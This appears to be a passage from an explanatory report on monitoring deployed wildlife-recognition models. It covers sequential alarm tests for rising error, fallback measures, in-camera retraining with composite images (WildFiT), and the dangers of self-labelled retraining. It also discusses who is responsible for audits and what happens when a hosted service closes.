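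*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes a test that users can check as often as they like. The user chooses a measure of error and a tolerated increase. The method uses labelled data to calculate an upper limit for the error under the old conditions and a lower limit for the error since deployment. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than the tolerance. The limits are wide enough to hold across all checks together, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level. The main advantage over tests on unlabelled data is that a change in the images should not raise an alarm if it does not increase the error.

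A simpler test based on the same mathematics works like a series of bets. Suppose a project accepts a miss rate of up to 10%. It starts with a score of 1, doubles the score for each labelled animal that the model missed, and multiplies it by 8/9 for each one that the model found. At a miss rate of exactly 10%, the average multiplier is:

0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1

The score therefore does not grow on average, and at lower miss rates it tends to shrink. The project can update it after every animal and raise the alarm when it reaches 20. By a theorem about fair bets, the chance of a false alarm is then at most 5%, however long the project continues. If the miss rate is higher from the start, the alarm comes on average after the following number of labelled animals.

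| True miss rate | Animals labelled before the alarm |
|---|---|
| 20% | about 75 |
| 30% | about 27 |
| 50% | about 12 |

At the port, the whale recogniser's recall fell from 0.90 to 0.50, and about 12 labelled whales would be enough to detect that drop. If independent observers record one in four of the 200 yearly approaches, collecting 12 takes about three months, and about 24 whales approach unprotected in that time. If the observers recorded every approach, the port would detect the drop in about three weeks, after six unprotected approaches. The port can compare the cost of the extra observers with the risk from the 18 additional unprotected approaches.

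A long period of good performance delays the alarm. After 100 animals with only five misses, the score is so far below 1 that a sudden rise in the miss rate to 50% would take about 38 animals to detect instead of 12. A method that tracks the average error since deployment is slow for a similar reason. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) cites several studies that test the current error instead. A project could also restart its score every season and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm each time.

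Labels often arrive late because staff may collect memory cards only after weeks or months, and someone then has to examine the images. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow for delayed labels, but no label-based test can detect errors that nobody has labelled yet. Sending a few random images by satellite, as ATLAS does with its sentinel clips, shortens the wait. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring* proposes combining labels with predictions from a second model. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) uses no labels, but any such method depends on assumptions that can only be checked with labels.

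### The fallback

An alarm is useful only if someone acts on it, and the right fallback depends on which error does more harm. The port would bring back its seasonal closure. A wind farm could stop its turbines for every large bird, much as Goldwind did while its model could not yet recognise sea eagles. A bait station that might poison quolls should stop offering bait, although foxes will then keep killing native animals unless people control them another way. If a survey relies on a recogniser that has failed an audit, the agency should not treat a lack of records as evidence that a species is absent, and should keep existing protection in place until people have checked the images.

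Old measures can become unavailable once a model has replaced them. A village that stopped posting night guards two years ago may have nobody willing to start again at short notice. Keeping a fallback ready costs money, and a project should subtract that cost from the savings it expects from the model.

A device that stops working also needs a fallback, because a lack of detections can be mistaken for an absence of animals. During Fang and colleagues' preliminary deployment at one riverside site, bad weather drained the battery and shut the system down five times. The median outage lasted 120 hours, and someone had to intervene each time to get it running again. Devices can send a short daily message to confirm that they are working, and a missing message can trigger the fallback just as a high error rate does.

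Software can prevent some silent failures too. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* explains that Trap Tracker RT, the alert system described earlier, rejects a list of species names that differs in length from the model's own list, since a mismatch would give animals the wrong names with high confidence. The system also never substitutes another model when the chosen one is unavailable.

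These details matter more when an alert triggers an action without a person checking it first. Since September 2026, three cameras at a Kenyan site run by Project PARC have used Trap Tracker RT to reduce conflict with elephants. When the model detects an elephant, the alert opens a valve on the water supply to a well shared with the local community. The site uses one of the single-stage models that found no animal in about a quarter of the African test images. Elephants may be easier to detect than the average species, but it would still be sensible to have someone who can open the valve by hand.

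### Repairing the model

Once the fallback is in place, the project can try to repair the model. Retraining on local labels can work very well when the fault is limited to one part of the model, as with BatNet, which needed retraining only in its detection step. But most parks cannot collect hundreds of labelled examples of every species, and conditions may change again before they finish.

Rastikerdar, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Situ Fine-Tuning of Wildlife Models in IoT-Enabled Camera Traps for Efficient Adaptation*, present WildFiT, a system that retrains a small recogniser inside the camera without new labels. They first showed that a small model's accuracy at three Serengeti cameras fell by 9 to 28 percentage points between the first third of the images and the last, even though its training data included some of the earliest images from the same camera.

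WildFiT uses the fact that a camera photographs its background constantly but animals only occasionally. Before deployment, the developers cut animals out of the training images and store the cutouts on the device. The device then checks for significant changes in the background or in the mix of species the model identifies. When it detects one, it pastes stored animals onto recent backgrounds, placing them roughly where they stood in the original images, grouping herd animals and using night backgrounds for nocturnal species. It tests the model on these composites and, if accuracy has dropped since the last update, retrains the model on composites.

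The table shows the mean accuracy at new locations for several ways of retraining the same network.

| Retrained on | Serengeti, first dataset | Serengeti, second dataset | Enonkishu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local images with the model's own labels | 55.4% | 58.3% | 39.3% |
| Local images with correct labels | 66.0% | 71.3% | 53.1% |
| Composites, once | 79.8% | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| Composites, repeated when needed | 91.6% | 88.9% | 76.2% |

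Training on correct local labels worked less well than training on composites because animals appeared rarely and at different times, so a local sample contained too few images of some species. A park that retrains its model on the first month of labelled images could have the same problem. The benefit of composites varied a lot between sites. In a separate test at 27 locations, they raised accuracy from 3.8% to 98.5% at one and from 93.8% to 95.1% at another.

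The method needs little power. Processing 37 days of images from one camera, including seven rounds of retraining, used 11.2 watt-hours, which three AA batteries can supply. However, the researchers replayed stored images instead of running the system in the field, and they used only images of the most common species, with one kind of animal in each image. A species new to the area has no stored cut-outs, so composites can't be used to train the model to recognise it or to show that the model misses it. WildFiT also decides whether to retrain by testing the model on its own composites, so people still need to label a sample of real images.

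Experts can change how ATLAS behaves without retraining it. The system includes a language model that reads their written instructions, and they can add rules after reviewing clips, such as a warning that air bubbles cause false alarms or a description of the markings that separate two species. Fang and colleagues tested these updates on recorded data. Averaged over four tasks, the system's decisions to send or withhold a clip matched the experts' for 87.4% of clips with the updates and 83.8% without them. The gain was largest, at 5.5 percentage points, for identifying other species and obstructions in the river. The updates also kept the system running longer, because it wasted less energy sending irrelevant clips. The agreement figures count missed clips and unnecessary ones together, so they do not show how many more salmon the experts would have seen.

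### When adaptation makes matters worse

Automatically retraining a model on its own unchecked labels is risky because it can reinforce the model's mistakes. If the model labels coyotes as wolves, the new training set will contain those errors. On the second Serengeti dataset, a model retrained this way was 58.3% accurate, while a model with no retraining was 70.0% accurate in a separate experiment. The two experiments were not set up identically, so the comparison only suggests that retraining lowered accuracy.

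Retraining can also make a model lose the ability to recognise animals that have not appeared recently. WildFiT limits this by making 20 more composites of every species than its recent frequency would give, and by mixing older backgrounds with new ones. Without such a safeguard, a model might gradually stop recognising a rare cat that passes the camera once a year, even while its average accuracy improves. Fixes can have other side effects. MegaDetector produced more false positives after training on snake images, and the system at Manzana missed eagles after its first update.

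An updated model is therefore a new model and needs another trial run. The project should test it on labelled images that nobody used for the repair, including old images of rare species, and keep the previous version in case the update is worse. Ammar and colleagues recommend documenting model versions and settings. This also protects long-term surveys, because an update that raises recall from 0.60 to 0.90 increases the number of records by half even if the population hasn't changed. Running both versions on the same archived images would show how much of a trend comes from the software.

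### Who has to do the work

Ammar and colleagues propose dividing responsibility among six groups. Researchers would validate and document models, conservation organisations would monitor the ones they deploy, and government agencies would check compliance. Funders would provide resources with conditions attached, journals would enforce reporting standards, and policymakers would set performance thresholds. They also call for explicit warnings when people use a model outside its validated conditions.

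This is a reasonable division, but it assigns duties to types of organisation. A particular wind farm or park still has to name the person who draws the audit sample and someone with the authority to switch to the fallback, including outside working hours. It should not leave the decision to switch only to people who lose money when the turbines stop. *Principles for navigating responsible use of AI for conservation* offers guiding questions for practitioners, funders and NGOs. A funder could also ask who will label the images in the third year and which budget will pay for it. Published studies are of limited help with the budget question, as Alsini found that costs appear only in studies oriented towards deployment.

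Responsibility can also shift suddenly when an outside provider closes its service. Conservation AI, a platform from a research group in Liverpool, received images by email from cameras in several countries, identified the animals on servers in Britain and sent alerts back. Its partners used it to monitor animals including giant pangolins in Uganda and mountain bongos in Kenya. The group has since retired the platform. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, whose author belongs to that group, cites the closure as an example of the danger of depending on one institution's funding and equipment. It does not link the closure to harm to any animal or person.

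A British conservation organisation and two sites in Kenya replaced the service with Trap Tracker RT, which the same group developed to run on a user's own computer. They no longer depend on a remote server, but they now have to provide reliable power, software updates, backups and security themselves. The web interface has no password protection, so users have to keep it off the network. According to the paper, such a system best suits organisations that already have some computing capacity or a partner who can provide it.

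Local ownership also makes shared problems harder to notice. Data on what the users' computers process is not collected centrally, so if a software update or a new type of camera raised the error rate at every site, each site would have to discover it alone. Sites could share their audit counts without sharing sensitive images. Users of a hosted service can prepare for its closure by keeping their own copies of the original images and audit labels, and by agreeing a notice period long enough to test the replacement.
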